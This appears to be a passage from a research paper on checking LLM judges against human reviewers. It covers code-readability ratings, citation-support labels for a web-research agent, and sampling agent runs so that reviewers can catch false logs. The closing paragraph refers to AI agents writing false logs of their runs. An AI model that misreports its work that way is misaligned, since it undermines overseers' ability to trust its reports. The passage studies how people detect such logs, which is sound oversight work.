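People can notice problems that every automated judge misses, but they need to check how large a gain is as well as which output is better. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a person who did not know the researchers' hypotheses rated 20 pairs of programs before and after a model had made them easier to read. The person and a model judge both preferred the revised version in nearly every pair, but the judge's ratings implied an improvement 2.8 times as large, a difference that comparing only their preferences would have missed. The paper does not establish which of them was right, and a single human rater is a weak standard.

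For the web-research agent, one author labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with this author on 91.1% of relevance decisions but only 80.0% of factual-support decisions. The judges used in the search agreed with the author no more often than Opus did, and they were more lenient. A sample like this can show which kinds of judgment need more human attention, although a reviewer from outside the project would be more independent.

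The main drawback of having reviewers check logs is the time it takes. If they find no false logs in 60 randomly chosen runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Checking those runs would take 20 hours at 20 minutes each, roughly the time Barke and colleagues needed to annotate a failure. The sample should come from the candidate that is about to win. If the 60 runs were spread across 30 candidates, only about two would come from the winner, and reviewers would probably miss occasional false logs.
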